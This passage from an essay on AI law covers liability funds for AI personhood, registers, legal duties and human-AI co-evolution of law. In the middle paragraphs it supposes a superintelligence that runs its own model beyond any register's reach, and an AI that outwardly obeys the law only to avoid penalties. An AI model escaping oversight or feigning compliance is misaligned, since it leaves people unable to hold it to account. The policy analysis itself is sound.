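"Delegated agency" would have described the first water plan well if ministers had set its purpose and limits. The term becomes less accurate as ministers lose the ability to say what those limits rule out, and it does not fit a program without an owner at all. Ministers could still be responsible for delegating the work, but the term would suggest control over the machine that they no longer had.

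The fear that new categories help companies escape blame applies most directly to personhood backed by a fixed fund. Leibo and colleagues suggest a digital version of the Roman *peculium*, a fund to cover the damage an AI causes. If a system with a $1 million fund causes a flood that does $40 million of damage, and liability stops at the fund, the victims lose $39 million and the developer can say that the responsible party has paid everything it had. A legislature could avoid this by making the AI an additional defendant and keeping its owner and developer liable for whatever its fund doesn't cover.

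### Enforcing a category on a stronger agent

Most of these schemes assume that someone can make the AI comply. A register gives people power over an AI only while the AI needs something from those who check the register. Today's AIs need a good deal, since large models are expensive to train and come from a few identifiable companies. A superintelligence that ran its own model on its own computers would not need anyone's certificate. Leibo and colleagues cite an argument that AIs with property would behave better because they would have something to lose, but this works only if someone else can take the property away.

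The legal duties O'Keefe proposes might last longer, because they depend partly on how developers build the machine. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* discusses systems that would take what the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the "internal point of view". Such a system would accept the law as a standard for its own conduct rather than obey only to avoid penalties, so it would still fulfil its duties when nobody could punish it. Anthropic hopes for something similar when it trains Claude to share the values in its constitution. But as long as the penalties work, a system that accepts the law looks the same from the outside as one that obeys only to avoid them.

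Kolt expects that in the long run humans and AI agents may reshape the law together, which he calls *coevolution*. He hopes this will preserve human agency and perhaps strengthen it. But if AI agents can draft and argue better than humans, and wait longer, they may determine most of the new legal categories. Humans would then be left hoping that the machines recognise them, as Chesterman foresaw.

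Categories that bind people can be enforced without controlling the machine. A state can hold a developer liable for what its systems do, forbid the sale of a system whose copies nobody can count, or punish someone who torments a machine that may be able to suffer. To do these things, it only has to be stronger than the companies and people within its borders. A legislature that wants such rules to shape a superintelligence has to pass them while developers still need its permission to build one.
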